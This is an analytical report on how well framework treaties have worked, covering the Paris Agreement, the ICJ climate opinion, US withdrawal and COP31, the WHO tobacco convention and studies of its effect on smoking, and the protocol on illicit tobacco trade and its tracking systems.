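In 2025, UNEP called the Paris Agreement "pivotal" to the fall in projected warming. It also credits the growth of wind and solar power with lowering the cost of cutting emissions. No study has convincingly separated the agreement's effect from that of wind and solar growth. Nearly every country joined Paris, so researchers cannot compare members with a group of non-members, as they did for Kyoto.

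The timing suggests that technology would have made much of the difference anyway. Solar panels had been getting cheaper for decades before 2015, helped by subsidies in Germany and Japan and later by mass production in China. Battery prices had fallen by more than half in the five years before the Paris conference. Solar deployment then exceeded even the most optimistic forecasts, including those made after governments published their first pledges, and the pledges cannot easily explain growth so far beyond them.

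But prices depend on policy too. Governments created the early markets for solar power, and many have since used national targets to justify subsidies, auctions and limits on coal. UNEP's 2026 review of more than 220 climate policies found that many had produced real cuts in emissions. Some of those policies would surely exist without the Paris Agreement, since China has its own reasons to dominate battery manufacturing and import less oil. Others, especially the long-term net-zero targets that spread after 2015, are harder to imagine without an agreed temperature goal and a regular date for announcing pledges.

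Global emissions grew by about 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year afterwards. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tonnes higher than the actual 58.4 billion. This difference reflects cheaper technology, national policies, slower economic growth in China and everything else that changed, so it is probably a generous upper limit on how much the agreement had reduced annual emissions by 2025. Between 2015 and 2025, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

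Cheaper technology has probably done more than the agreement to lower projected warming. Paris may have helped to spread that technology, but the weak 2035 pledges suggest that governments have been slow to strengthen their commitments as costs have fallen.

### What the International Court of Justice said

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The General Assembly had requested it after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. An advisory opinion does not bind governments, but national courts and lawyers treat it as an authoritative reading of the law.

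The court rejected many governments' view that the agreement left the content of a pledge almost entirely to them. It held that parties must file "successive and progressive" pledges, which makes progression a duty rather than an expectation. It also held that each pledge must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and that together the pledges must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The court took 1.5°C as the parties' primary target because they had agreed in later COP decisions to pursue it.

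The court distinguished between two kinds of duty. Preparing and filing a pledge is an obligation of result, so a state that files nothing is in breach. Carrying out the pledge is an obligation of conduct, so a state that makes a serious effort and misses its target has not necessarily broken the law. But the standard of effort is demanding, and it varies with a state's capabilities and past emissions. The court also held that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the conduct and, in some circumstances, pay compensation.

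The 2035 pledges as a whole are inadequate by the court's standard, since full implementation would still lead to about 2.6°C of warming. Showing that any particular pledge is unlawful is much harder, because the opinion contains no formula for dividing the necessary cuts among states, and every government can argue that others are responsible for the shortfall. The compliance committee has no power to settle the question. Litigants can take it to national courts, but those courts differ greatly in how far they will review climate policy.

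Most states filed their 2035 pledges after the court's opinion. If the opinion made the pledges more ambitious, the effect is not visible in the global totals, but many governments would have settled their targets before the court ruled.

### The United States leaves, twice

President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The agreement did not allow a party to give notice until three years after its entry into force, so the withdrawal took effect only in November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Biden within months. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later. It ended the international pledge that the Biden administration had filed in December 2024, to cut emissions by 61–66 per cent from 2005 levels by 2035.

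In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would also leave the climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Withdrawal from the convention takes effect a year after formal notice and would make a return to Paris harder. Biden was able to rejoin Paris with a letter that took effect after 30 days because the United States was still a party to the convention. A future president would have to rejoin the convention first, and American lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be valid or whether two-thirds of senators would have to approve the convention again.

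Climate Action Tracker calculated that removing the American pledge and net-zero target adds only 0.06–0.07°C to projected warming by 2100. The estimate includes the missing American cuts but leaves out any effect on other governments, which might do less because a rich competitor has stopped trying to cut emissions.

American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's. The Los Angeles Times reports that UNEP attributed the increase to growing demand for electricity and a recovery in coal power. The increase came before the US withdrawal took legal effect. The administration had also ended tax credits for solar and wind projects and ordered coal plants to stay open past their planned closing dates. Membership in the treaty did not prevent these decisions, which came from the same domestic politics as the withdrawal.

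In 2019 Sachs described two ways the agreement might fail. In a "Breakup", other large emitters would follow the United States out, or developing countries would leave together over unpaid finance. In a "Breakdown", the agreement would remain the main forum for climate talks but have only a modest effect, as parties missed their pledges or weakened later ones. By late 2026 "Breakdown" fitted better. The other large emitters were still taking part, and 154 parties had filed new pledges, but these had barely changed the outlook.

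### Antalya ends without a common text

COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, was the first annual conference after the second American withdrawal took effect. It ended on 22 November 2026, almost 50 hours late, with dozens of decisions on separate subjects but no overall political statement. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, had proposed two such statements under the name "Antalya Pact".

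The main dispute was over fossil fuels. In Dubai in 2023, governments had used the outcome of the first stocktake to call for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", the first time a COP had done so. Many wanted to reaffirm that call in Antalya. The final draft acknowledged that warming would exceed 1.5°C but did not mention fossil fuels, and it kept references to carbon capture and storage, which opponents feared would be used to justify further oil and gas production. According to the Mail & Guardian, the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and other countries objected, so neither text passed.

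At Antalya, states that wanted stronger action used the consensus rule to block a draft they considered too weak, although consensus usually helps the states that want the least action. They avoided endorsing a retreat from what was agreed in Dubai, but they also lost the draft's calls for action on methane, forests and electrification. Greenpeace's head of delegation supported the refusal but called the lack of a deal a failure for the communities most exposed to climate change.

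Ani Dasgupta, who heads the World Resources Institute, blamed political leaders rather than the Paris Agreement. His view is reasonable, because the agreement doesn't require an overall statement at each COP, and governments must still file pledges and reports without one. Governments also agreed on a task force to develop the 59 indicators for measuring adaptation to climate change, and they extended until November 2029 a programme on protecting workers and communities during the move away from fossil fuels. But they failed to extend the work programme on cutting emissions and left it for further talks, although it is much closer to the agreement's central purpose.

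The conference also suggests that the next stocktake, in 2028, will be harder. Governments must agree on its conclusions by consensus, and the stocktake is meant to inform the pledges that states file in 2030. In Dubai, governments agreed to name fossil fuels in the conclusions. If they cannot do so again in 2028, states will still have to file new pledges, but with less shared guidance on what to include.

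## The tobacco convention

In 2003 governments applied the framework design to tobacco by adopting the World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. It is much more detailed than the ozone and climate conventions because negotiators wrote specific duties into the first text instead of leaving them all to protocols. It lists the laws its parties should pass and sets deadlines for some of them. The convention entered into force in February 2005 and now has 183 parties, with about 90 per cent of the world's population.

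### A framework with the duties written in

The legal scholars Allyn Taylor and Ruth Roemer advised WHO in 1995 to start with a framework convention and add protocols later. In *Origins of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Taylor, Roemer and Lariviere (2005) recall that some WHO officials resisted the idea before WHO's member states voted in 1996 to pursue it. In *20 Years of FCTC*, a memoir of the negotiations, Munzer mentions other options WHO had, such as negotiating a treaty between tobacco-producing and tobacco-consuming countries or adding tobacco to the existing narcotics convention. He thinks the framework was the most adaptable choice but also saw a danger that it would be "too general and too flimsy" to support immediate action.

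*WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a 2003 article in the *BMJ*, answered doubts about whether a convention would work by citing the fall in CFC use after two ozone treaties, the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. The article predicted that governments would negotiate protocols on specific subjects. They have since agreed on only one, which covers illicit trade.

Tobacco also differs from CFCs in that a country that cuts smoking gets most of the health benefit itself, whatever its neighbours do, and a tobacco tax brings in revenue. Governments therefore have less reason to wait for one another than they do with carbon emissions. The cross-border problems are mainly smuggling, advertising, and companies that can move their marketing to countries with weaker laws. These conditions probably made it easier for governments to accept specific duties in the first text. They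 also make the treaty's effect harder to measure, because many governments would have acted without it.

The convention's main duties vary a good deal in firmness.

| Article | Duty | Main qualification | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3, industry influence | Parties "shall act to protect" health policy from the tobacco industry's interests | "In accordance with national law" | None |
| 6, tax and price | Parties "should" adopt measures, which "may include" taxes | Each state keeps its right to set its own taxes | None |
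| 8, smoke-free places | Parties "shall" protect people in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | Applies where the national government has jurisdiction | None |
| 11, packaging | Parties "shall" ban misleading packaging and require rotating health warnings | Warnings "should" cover half the main display areas but "shall" cover at least 30 per cent | Three years |
| 13, advertising | Parties "shall" ban all advertising, promotion and sponsorship | States whose constitutions prevent a full ban must restrict advertising instead | Five years |

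Each state's deadlines run from the date the convention takes effect for that state. Bettcher and colleagues point out that a state cannot choose which duties to accept when it joins. Article 2.1 encourages parties to go further than the text requires.

The convention's wording is weakest on tax, although tobacco researchers widely regard higher taxes as the most effective measure. Governments guard their control of taxation, so negotiators could get little more than a recommendation.

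The firmer wording did not clearly lead to more action. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) reports how many of 126 countries met WHO's highest standard on each measure. Between 2007 and 2014 the number rose from 3 to 28 for tax, from 7 to 35 for smoke-free places, from 7 to 32 for warnings, and from 4 to 16 for advertising bans. Tax policy, which had no deadline and the loosest wording, improved as much as warnings and more than advertising bans. The comparison is rough because the standards differ in difficulty, but it does not support the idea that a firmly worded duty with a deadline is enough to produce action.

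By 2014, 51 of the 126 countries did not meet WHO's highest standard on any of the study's five measures, which also included help with quitting. Only one country met it on all five. Many parties were by then past their three-year and five-year deadlines. Falling short of WHO's highest standard is not always a breach of the treaty, since the standard requires warnings to include pictures and to be larger than the treaty's minimum. But the convention has no penalties for parties that do breach it.

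### Guidelines, and how judges used them

Governments have tightened the convention mostly through guidelines adopted by its Conference of the Parties (COP). The guidelines on Article 8 call for comprehensive smoke-free laws within five years, a deadline the article itself lacks. They also reject separate smoking rooms and ventilation as substitutes for a ban. The packaging guidelines recommend warnings that include pictures and cover more than half the pack. The packaging and advertising guidelines both recommend that governments consider plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours and leaves the product name in a standard typeface.

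In 2008 the COP also adopted guidelines on Article 5.3, published in WHO's *Guidelines for implementation*. These guidelines advise officials to meet the tobacco industry only when regulation requires it, to hold any meetings openly, and to refuse partnerships with the industry. Partial guidelines on the contents of tobacco products urge governments to restrict ingredients that make smoking more palatable, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO FCTC Overview Guidelines 2026* (2026).

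None of this is binding in the way a Montreal Protocol adjustment is, but the guidelines have helped governments in court, especially in two disputes.

The first began in Uruguay, which in 2008 and 2009 limited each cigarette brand to a single version and required warnings on 80 per cent of the front and back of packs. Philip Morris, an international cigarette company, claimed compensation under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. Switzerland had signed the tobacco convention but never ratified it. WHO and the convention's secretariat sent the arbitrators a written submission supporting the measures. In July 2016 the tribunal rejected all of the company's claims and ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

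The convention mattered mainly as evidence in support of Uruguay's measures. Philip Morris argued that Uruguay had not studied whether the measures would work. The tribunal replied that a country with limited resources did not need to produce its own research when the convention and its guidelines were already based on a large body of research. One arbitrator, Gary Born, dissented on the single-version rule, which neither the convention nor its guidelines specifically recommended. His dissent suggests that a measure is easier to defend the more closely it follows the convention and its guidelines.

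The second dispute concerned Australia, which in December 2012 became the first country to require plain packaging. Honduras, Cuba, the Dominican Republic and Indonesia complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the law restricted trade more than necessary and unjustifiably limited the use of trademarks. Of the four, only Honduras was a party to the tobacco convention. A WTO panel ruled for Australia in 2018, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld the result in 2020.

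Australia asked the panel to treat the guidelines as an international standard, which would have created a presumption that its law was not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The panel declined, but it found that the guidelines supported Australia's case that the law was a justified health measure. The guidelines, which governments had adopted as advice, therefore helped Australia defend its law against states that had never joined the treaty.

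Both governments had strong evidence of their own and might have won anyway. The guidelines probably do more for countries that cannot afford years of litigation, because they make suing less promising for a company. But they help only governments that already want to act, and no tribunal in either case could have ordered a reluctant party to pass a smoking ban.

### Has smoking fallen faster because of the treaty?

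*A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries* cites estimates that the share of people aged 15 or over who smoke fell from 27.8 to 19.6 per cent between 1990 and 2019. The number of smokers still rose, from 0.99 to 1.14 billion, because the population grew. WHO estimates published in October 2025, which cover all tobacco use, show a fall from 1.38 billion users in 2000 to 1.2 billion in 2024, about one adult in five.

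Smoking was already declining before 2003, so these figures cannot show whether the treaty helped. Three large studies of the treaty's effect seem to reach different conclusions partly because they address different questions.

| Study | What it measures | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, 2019 | Cigarettes per adult in 71 countries | Earlier trends, and a forecast from economic and political data | No significant global change after 2003 |
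| Gravely and colleagues, 2017 | Share of people who smoke in 126 countries | Countries that adopted more or fewer measures, adjusted for region, income and membership | 0.94 percentage points lower for each added measure |
| Paraje and colleagues, 2024 | Smokers aged 10–24, and quitting at 45–59, in 170 countries plus China | Trends in the ten years before ratification, with no country-level controls | 24 million fewer young smokers, leaving out China |

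Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, used data from 1970 to 2015 for countries that smoke over 95 per cent of the world's cigarettes. Their first method was an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the years before an event and checks whether the later data depart from it. They applied it to the yearly change in cigarettes per adult, because they wanted to know whether the decline had sped up. In simplified form:

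yearly change = a + b × year + c × (after 2003) + d × (years since 2003)

The last two terms apply only after 2003. *c* would be negative if the treaty had immediately made consumption fall faster, and *d* would be negative if that effect had grown over time. The estimates were +24 cigarettes for *c* (95 per cent confidence interval −1 to +49) and +1.7 for *d* (−3.2 to +6.7). Neither differs significantly from zero, and both are in the direction of a slower decline. The conclusion was the same when the starting point was moved to 1999, when negotiations began, or to the year in which the treaty became binding on each country.

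The second method used each country's economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of development to forecast how much its people would have smoked after 2003 without the convention. By 2008 people were smoking about 150 more cigarettes per adult a year than forecast, but only a gap of more than 364 would have fallen outside the 95 per cent range. A gap of 364 is about one cigarette a day for every adult, including non-smokers, so the model could have missed quite a large effect in either direction.

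The global average also combined opposite trends. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies may have shifted their marketing to poorer countries as richer ones tightened their laws, much as factories can move to countries without carbon limits. They also point to rising incomes, which made cigarettes more affordable in Asia, and to the European Union's requirement that new members adopt strict tobacco laws. Their data cannot separate these explanations.

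Gravely and colleagues found that countries that adopted more of five measures recommended by the treaty at the highest standard between 2007 and 2014 had larger falls in smoking between 2005 and 2015. Each extra measure was associated with a fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 after adjusting for region, income and membership of the convention. Some of this association may not be causal, because governments may be more likely to adopt strict laws where people are already turning against smoking. Two of the researchers worked for WHO, and a third had until recently. But other evidence also suggests that these policies reduce smoking. In *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence*, Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) estimated that the world would have had about 100 million fewer smokers if, in 2009, 155 countries had adopted the strictest smoking, warning and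 advertising rules and raised cigarette prices substantially.

The treaty's own effect on smoking depends on whether it led governments to adopt these policies. Gravely and colleagues found that a measure was associated with about the same fall in smoking whether or not a country had joined. Parties adopted more measures, however. The study's figures imply that the 116 parties in the sample added an average of 0.83 measures each by 2014, and the ten non-parties 0.4. If membership caused the whole difference and each measure lowered smoking by 0.94 percentage points, joining would have lowered smoking by about 0.4 points over the decade, compared with a total fall of 2.6 points among the parties. The calculation is crude because ten non-parties make a poor comparison group and it ignores laws that fell short of the highest standard. Still, it suggests that the treaty may have had only a small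 effect even though the evidence for the policies is strong.

In *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, Hiilamo and Glantz (2021) found that countries that had ratified the convention earlier were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings, even after accounting for each country's previous policies, income and administrative capacity. This is reasonable evidence that the convention spread these laws, although governments that ratified early may already have been keener to control tobacco.

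*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) gives the most favourable estimate of the treaty's own effect. It also used interrupted time series, but lined countries up by year of ratification and compared the ten years before with the ten years after. It focused on people under 25, who are most likely to be starting to smoke, and on whether smokers had quit by ages 45–59. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million (15.5 per cent) fewer young smokers than the earlier trend predicted, and 2 million more people had quit.

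The interval around the 24 million runs from 0.4 to 47.6 million, so it barely excludes zero. The estimates also leave out China, which has about a third of the world's smokers and where the youth smoking rate rose after ratification. Paraje and colleagues justify the exclusion by citing China's state-owned tobacco industry, but an estimate of the treaty's global effect has to include its largest market.

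The data are a more serious problem. Many countries lack regular smoking surveys, so the dataset fills the gaps with modelled figures, which tend to be smooth. An interrupted time series analysis tests for sudden breaks, and smoothing can hide them or spread them over several years. Hoffman and colleagues had built their own dataset to avoid this. Paraje and colleagues reran their analysis on 65 countries with more surveys and got similar results, which reduces the concern but does not remove it.

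The study's projections can also be hard to believe. In low-income countries, about 8.7 per cent of young people smoked before ratification, 8.6 per cent in the year of ratification and 8.2 per cent afterwards. Yet the study estimates that ratification had cut the rate by 37 per cent after ten years, which implies that without the treaty youth smoking would have jumped to roughly 13 per cent after years of hardly changing. The model fitted a cubic curve to the ten years before ratification and extended it for another ten, and such curves can bend sharply beyond the data they were fitted to. Low-income countries had only 9 million of the 153 million young smokers in the study, but the worldwide estimate of 24 million uses the same kind of curve.

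Paraje and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Hoffman and colleagues for starting in 2003, when only five countries had ratified, and for relying on consumption data back to 1970. The criticism of the older data is fair, but Hoffman and colleagues had also tested each country's own ratification date. They found a faster decline in rich countries, while Paraje and colleagues found that youth smoking fell more slowly in rich countries after ratification and improved most in the poorest. Part of the difference may arise because one study measured cigarettes and the other young smokers, but the disagreement is still a reason not to attribute either pattern to the treaty.

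Paraje and colleagues estimated a 22 per cent cut in youth smoking in the 23 countries where tax rose by at least ten percentage points of the retail price, compared with 7 per cent elsewhere. This fits well with the evidence on policies. Governments' actions after ratifying apparently mattered more than ratification itself, and the largest difference involved taxation, where the treaty's requirements are weakest.

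An industry analysis by Benjamin Dessart of Universal Corporation, a tobacco leaf supplier, compared 48 European countries and found no significant relationship between how fully they had carried out the convention and how far tobacco use fell between 2000 and 2025. Tobacco Reporter's *GTNF Keynote Challenges Tobacco Control’s Approach* (2026) reports an R-squared of 0.02 and a p-value of 0.32. A comparison of 48 countries that does not account for income or earlier policies could easily miss a real effect. Nearly all of these countries had joined the convention, so the comparison also provides little evidence about the effect of joining.

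Together, the studies provide good evidence that taxes, bans and warnings reduce smoking, and fair evidence that the convention helped some of these laws spread. Nobody has shown convincingly how much the treaty has reduced smoking worldwide.

### States that stayed out

The United States and Germany were the main holdouts in the last negotiating round in February 2003, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *The Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Germany later ratified the treaty. The United States signed it in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate. Argentina, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Haiti, Indonesia, Morocco and Switzerland are also not parties to it.

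Membership in the convention is a poor predictor of how much people smoke. Tobacco use has fallen substantially in the United States, which is not a party but where federal, state and local governments adopted many of the same policies on their own. Indonesia, also not a party, has some of the highest male smoking rates in the world, but so do several parties. The absence of Switzerland and the United States does weaken the treaty somewhat, because both are home to large cigarette companies and the convention does not oblige either government to keep those companies out of health policy.

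### Nicotine products divide the parties

When governments negotiated the convention, cigarettes dominated the market and modern e-cigarettes had barely appeared. The treaty defines a tobacco product as one made at least partly from tobacco leaf. Heated tobacco fits that definition, but e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches, which can be made without leaf, do not clearly fit it. The treaty's specific duties were an advantage in 2005, but they are less useful for products its negotiators did not have in mind, and governments have to extend them through the COP.

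At COP11, held in Geneva in November 2025, the parties to the tobacco convention failed to agree on either of two rival drafts on nicotine addiction. Broto reports in *Cumbre antitabaco acaba sin consenso sobre cómo combatir nuevas estrategias de tabacaleras* that one draft encouraged measures against the tobacco industry's new products, while parts of the other matched the industry's arguments. The parties decide by consensus, so neither draft passed, and the subject moved to COP12 in Yerevan, Armenia, in 2027.

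Companies present the new products as harm reduction, a less dangerous alternative for people who would otherwise smoke. CAPHRA's *FCTC’s failure to uphold harm reduction risks global public health* (2025), a statement by an Asian coalition that supports this approach, notes that Article 1(d) of the convention includes harm reduction in its definition of tobacco control. But the definition also includes reducing tobacco consumption and exposure to smoke, so it cannot settle whether e-cigarettes mostly replace cigarettes or attract new users. WHO argues that the products are still harmful and addictive, and about 15 million young people already use them.

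The ozone talks became easier once DuPont had substitutes to sell and agreed to stop making CFCs. Cigarette companies also say they have a substitute, but they still sell cigarettes, and a substitute that attracts people who have never smoked brings them new customers. Health officials therefore have more reason to distrust the industry's enthusiasm for substitutes than ozone negotiators had to distrust DuPont's.

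Dessart argues that tobacco policy would be better if industry could take part, as energy companies do at climate conferences. The convention's secretariat disagrees and blames industry interference for much of the deadlock. Before the conference, it warned that companies try to place sympathetic people in national delegations (Observador, *OMS alerta contra "estratégia deliberada" da indústria para minar controlo do tabaco*, 2025). An unnamed delegate from an EU country, quoted in Swissinfo's *La lotta mondiale contro il tabacco è ostacolata dalle ingerenze dell'industria*, said that many delegations repeated the same arguments, sometimes word for word. The repetition suggests industry influence, though a government can also defend e-cigarettes because it believes they help smokers quit. Article 5.3 was meant to prevent such interference, but each government chooses its own delegates, so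 the rule is weakest in the countries where the industry has most influence.

The decisions that did pass mostly invite governments to consider measures. *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment, liability*, an account from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists decisions on tobacco waste, companies' legal liability and funding. The funding decision reaffirmed that countries should raise the money for tobacco control at home, whereas the ozone regime pays developing countries' extra costs.

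The COP also received a list of measures that go beyond the treaty, including generational bans, under which nobody born after a certain date may ever buy cigarettes. The decision, WHO FCTC's *Forward-looking tobacco control measures* (2025), invites parties "to note" the measures and describes them as voluntary. Earlier guidelines recommended particular policies, but this decision leaves the choice entirely to each government. A country that adopts a generational ban might still cite the decision in court, as Uruguay and Australia did with the guidelines.

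Many parties have yet to adopt measures set out in the convention twenty years ago. *Placing smoking prevalence in the context of tobacco control measures in Europe* reports that only Africa and South-East Asia were on course to meet WHO's target of cutting smoking by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2025, while Europe was heading for a 17 per cent cut. In July 2026 the health ministers of Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia promised comprehensive smoke-free laws for workplaces, public transport and indoor public places. Tobacco Reporter's *Western Balkans Commit to Stronger Tobacco Policies* (2026) puts adult smoking in these countries at between 21 and 40 per cent. All five joined the convention before 2010, so under the convention's guidelines they should have had such laws by the middle of the last decade.

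## The protocol on illicit tobacco trade

The tobacco convention's only protocol deals with smuggling, counterfeiting and other illicit trade in tobacco. Governments decided in 2007 to negotiate it and adopted it in 2012, but it did not enter into force until 2018. It turned a loose recommendation in the convention into detailed duties with deadlines, as supporters of the framework design hope protocols will. By August 2026 it had 73 parties, compared with the convention's 183. The international tracking system that the protocol's parties had promised to set up by 2023 was hardly working two years later.

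### Why smuggling came first

Cigarettes made legally in one country can pass through a second and be sold untaxed on the street in a third. The third country's government can do little about this on its own, because the factory and shipping records are abroad. Article 15 of the convention already required parties to mark packs to help show their origin. But it only required them to "consider, as appropriate" developing a tracking regime, and it created no system for exchanging the records.

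Finance ministries, even those that disliked health officials' advice on tax rates, had their own reason to support a protocol on smuggling. Untaxed cigarettes encourage smoking because they are cheap, and they also deprive the state of revenue. EnviroNews Nigeria's *UN treaty talks conclude with calls for cooperation to tackle illicit tobacco trade* cites independent estimates that illicit trade makes up about 11 per cent of the world tobacco market, and that ending it could raise an extra $47.4 billion a year in tax.

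At their first meeting in 2006, the convention's parties considered protocols on illicit trade and on cross-border advertising. They dealt with advertising through guidelines. For illicit trade, they asked experts to draft a template for a protocol, and in 2007 they set up a negotiating body open to every party.

### Eleven years from mandate to entry into force

The negotiating body met five times between 2008 and 2012. WHO's edition of the treaty, attached to Vanuatu's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products (Ratification) Act* (2019), includes a short history of the talks. By March 2010 delegates had agreed on 26 provisions, including those on tracking, and were still discussing another 23. They had not decided how to pay for the protocol or whether it should cover extradition and legal assistance between states. The convention's COP adopted the final text by consensus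 in Seoul in November 2012.

The protocol then needed 40 ratifications to enter into force, which took almost six years. The convention had needed the same number and entered into force in under two years.

Signing the protocol often did not lead to ratification. Thirteen governments signed in the first two days, in January 2013, and seven of them (China, Libya, Myanmar, South Africa, South Korea, Syria and Tunisia) have still not ratified it. Even governments that wanted to join could take years to complete the formalities. Vanuatu's ratification act received assent in December 2019 and took effect in May 2023, but the government did not deposit its accession until September 2025.

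The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol To Eliminate Illicit Trade In Tobacco Products* shows which states have not joined the protocol. The most important is China, which makes more cigarettes than any other country. The United States and Indonesia are also large producers, but they cannot join the protocol until they join the convention. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and the United Arab Emirates belong to the convention but not to the protocol. Belarus is a major source of cigarettes smuggled into the European Union, and the Emirates' free zones have long been a hub for making and reshipping cigarettes. Records from these countries would be more useful to a tracking system than records from most of the countries that have joined.

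### How a pack acquires a history

Article 8, on tracking and tracing, is the core of the protocol. Tracking means following a product forward through the supply chain, and tracing means working out afterwards where it has been. A system that meets the protocol's requirements works roughly like this:

1. Each pack receives a unique code that nobody can remove, either printed on it or on a stamp. Cartons and shipping cases also carry codes, so a warehouse can record hundreds of packs with one scan.
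2. The code links to a record of when and where the factory made the pack, on which machine, and for which market. The record also names the first buyer not affiliated with the manufacturer and includes the invoice and payment details.
3. Later shipments, warehouses and known buyers go into the same record, in a database that the government controls. Each party must extend its system until it covers the point at which all taxes and duties have been paid.
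4. A party that seizes a suspicious pack can request its record through a global information-sharing focal point at the convention's secretariat. The party holding the record may not unreasonably withhold it.

Suppose customs officers find untaxed cigarettes whose codes show that a factory abroad made them for sale in a third country. The last entry in their tracking record places them in a free-zone warehouse, so investigators know where to start and whom to question. If the same wholesaler appears in many such cases, they can also ask why the manufacturer kept supplying it. The protocol requires parties to make companies check their customers and sell only as much as the intended market would plausibly buy.

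The system is little help with counterfeit packs or packs from countries that keep no records. An officer can tell from a missing or invalid code that something is wrong, but not who made the pack.

### Codentify and the question of control

Article 8 forbids governments from delegating their tracking duties to the tobacco industry and limits their contact with it to what is "strictly necessary". Governments may still require the industry to pay for the tracking.

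Negotiators had good reason to be wary of the tobacco industry. In the 1990s, much of the world's smuggled tobacco was genuine branded product that had left the factory legally and disappeared in transit. In 2004 Philip Morris International agreed to pay $1.25 billion to settle a smuggling dispute with the European Community, without admitting wrongdoing. It then developed Codentify, a system that prints a coded number on each pack at the factory, and licensed it to its three largest international competitors. The companies promoted Codentify to governments as a ready-made way to comply with the protocol.

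Codentify was cheap and already worked on fast production lines, but critics objected that it relied on manufacturers to supply the evidence against themselves. If a factory produced a batch off the books, the company could simply not report it, and the batch would be missing from the government's database. A printed number is also easy to copy, so a counterfeiter could put one valid code on thousands of packs, and each would pass a simple check. Audits and software that looks for repeated codes can reduce both risks, but many of the governments most attracted by a cheap system are poorly equipped to audit it.

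In 2016 the companies transferred Codentify to Inexto, a Swiss firm whose staff included former Philip Morris employees. Since then the dispute has been about how independent of the industry a tracking system must be. In the European Union's system, which began in 2019, each member state appoints a body with no industry ties to issue the codes, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol* (2023). But manufacturers choose and pay the firms that store the data, subject to the European Commission's approval, and campaigners argue that this breaches the ban on delegation. The arrangement is safer than letting companies generate and keep their own codes, although storage firms still have a commercial reason to please the manufacturers.

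The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Collection of information on tracking and tracing systems* reports that most parties hire outside suppliers, usually through a public tender. Only one of the parties interviewed had built the technology inside its government.

### Missed deadlines

The parties together had to establish the global regime by September 2023, five years after the protocol entered into force. Each party also had five years from the date its own membership began to put unique codes on cigarettes, and ten years to put them on other tobacco products.

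In the spring of 2023, a few months before the first deadlines, 35 of the 62 parties due to report said they had a tracking system. The secretariat could not tell from their answers whether the systems met the protocol's requirements.

The next round of reports did not settle how many parties comply fully with Article 8. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol* (2025) drew on reports from 46 of the 69 parties required to submit them. Of these 46, 70 per cent mark cigarette packs in some way, and 91 per cent of those include a unique identifier, or about 29 parties. Six EU members that did not report use the Union's system, which brings the total to at least 35, about half of the parties due to report. Fewer than 35 may comply fully, because a unique identifier is only the first part of what Article 8 requires, and many parties' systems do not collect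 all the information it lists.

Exports are a particular weakness. Only 56 per cent of the parties that mark cigarettes mark those for export, although some of the others may not export any. Genuine cigarettes that disappear on their way abroad were one of the main problems the system was supposed to solve.

Parties have also made more progress with rules at home than with cooperation abroad:

| Measure | Share of the 46 reporting parties, 2025 |
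|---|---|
| Require a licence to import cigarettes | 89% |
| Require a licence to make cigarettes | 80% |
| Require everyone in the supply chain to keep full records | 74% |
| Require companies to check their business partners | 44% |
| Shared enforcement information with other countries | 41% |
| Worked with other countries to investigate offences | 33% |
| Gave legal assistance in criminal cases | 22% |

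Some countries may have received no requests, so low figures for cooperation do not necessarily mean that countries failed to cooperate. Still, governments negotiated a protocol largely because they needed one another's records and investigators, and they have used the provisions for this kind of help least. In 2023 only three parties said they had used the protocol for extradition.

The global focal point opened on 26 September 2023, almost exactly on the deadline, but as an interim service through which officials manually exchange encrypted messages. It began as a voluntary trial open only to members of a working group. In July 2025 parties were still naming the people who would run it in their countries, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global information-sharing focal point* (2025), and there was no information on its use.

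### Has illicit trade fallen?

The parties' data cannot show whether the protocol has reduced illicit trade. Parties must report their seizures, but so few supplied useful figures in 2023 that the secretariat could not identify any pattern. Seizures are also a poor measure of illicit trade, because they can rise when customs officers get better at finding smuggled tobacco or when smuggling increases.

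National experience is mixed. Brazil began tracking domestically made cigarettes around 2008. Researchers at its National Cancer Institute later estimated that the illicit share of cigarettes smoked there rose from about 29 per cent in 2012 to 43 per cent in 2016. Tax increases had made legal cigarettes more expensive, and cheap ones were coming in from Paraguay, which Brazil's tracking system did not cover. Paraguay joined the protocol only in 2022. In the United Kingdom, official estimates of the illicit share fell from about a fifth in 2000 to about a tenth by the early 2010s. The decline came years before the country introduced unique codes, so it was probably due to customs enforcement.

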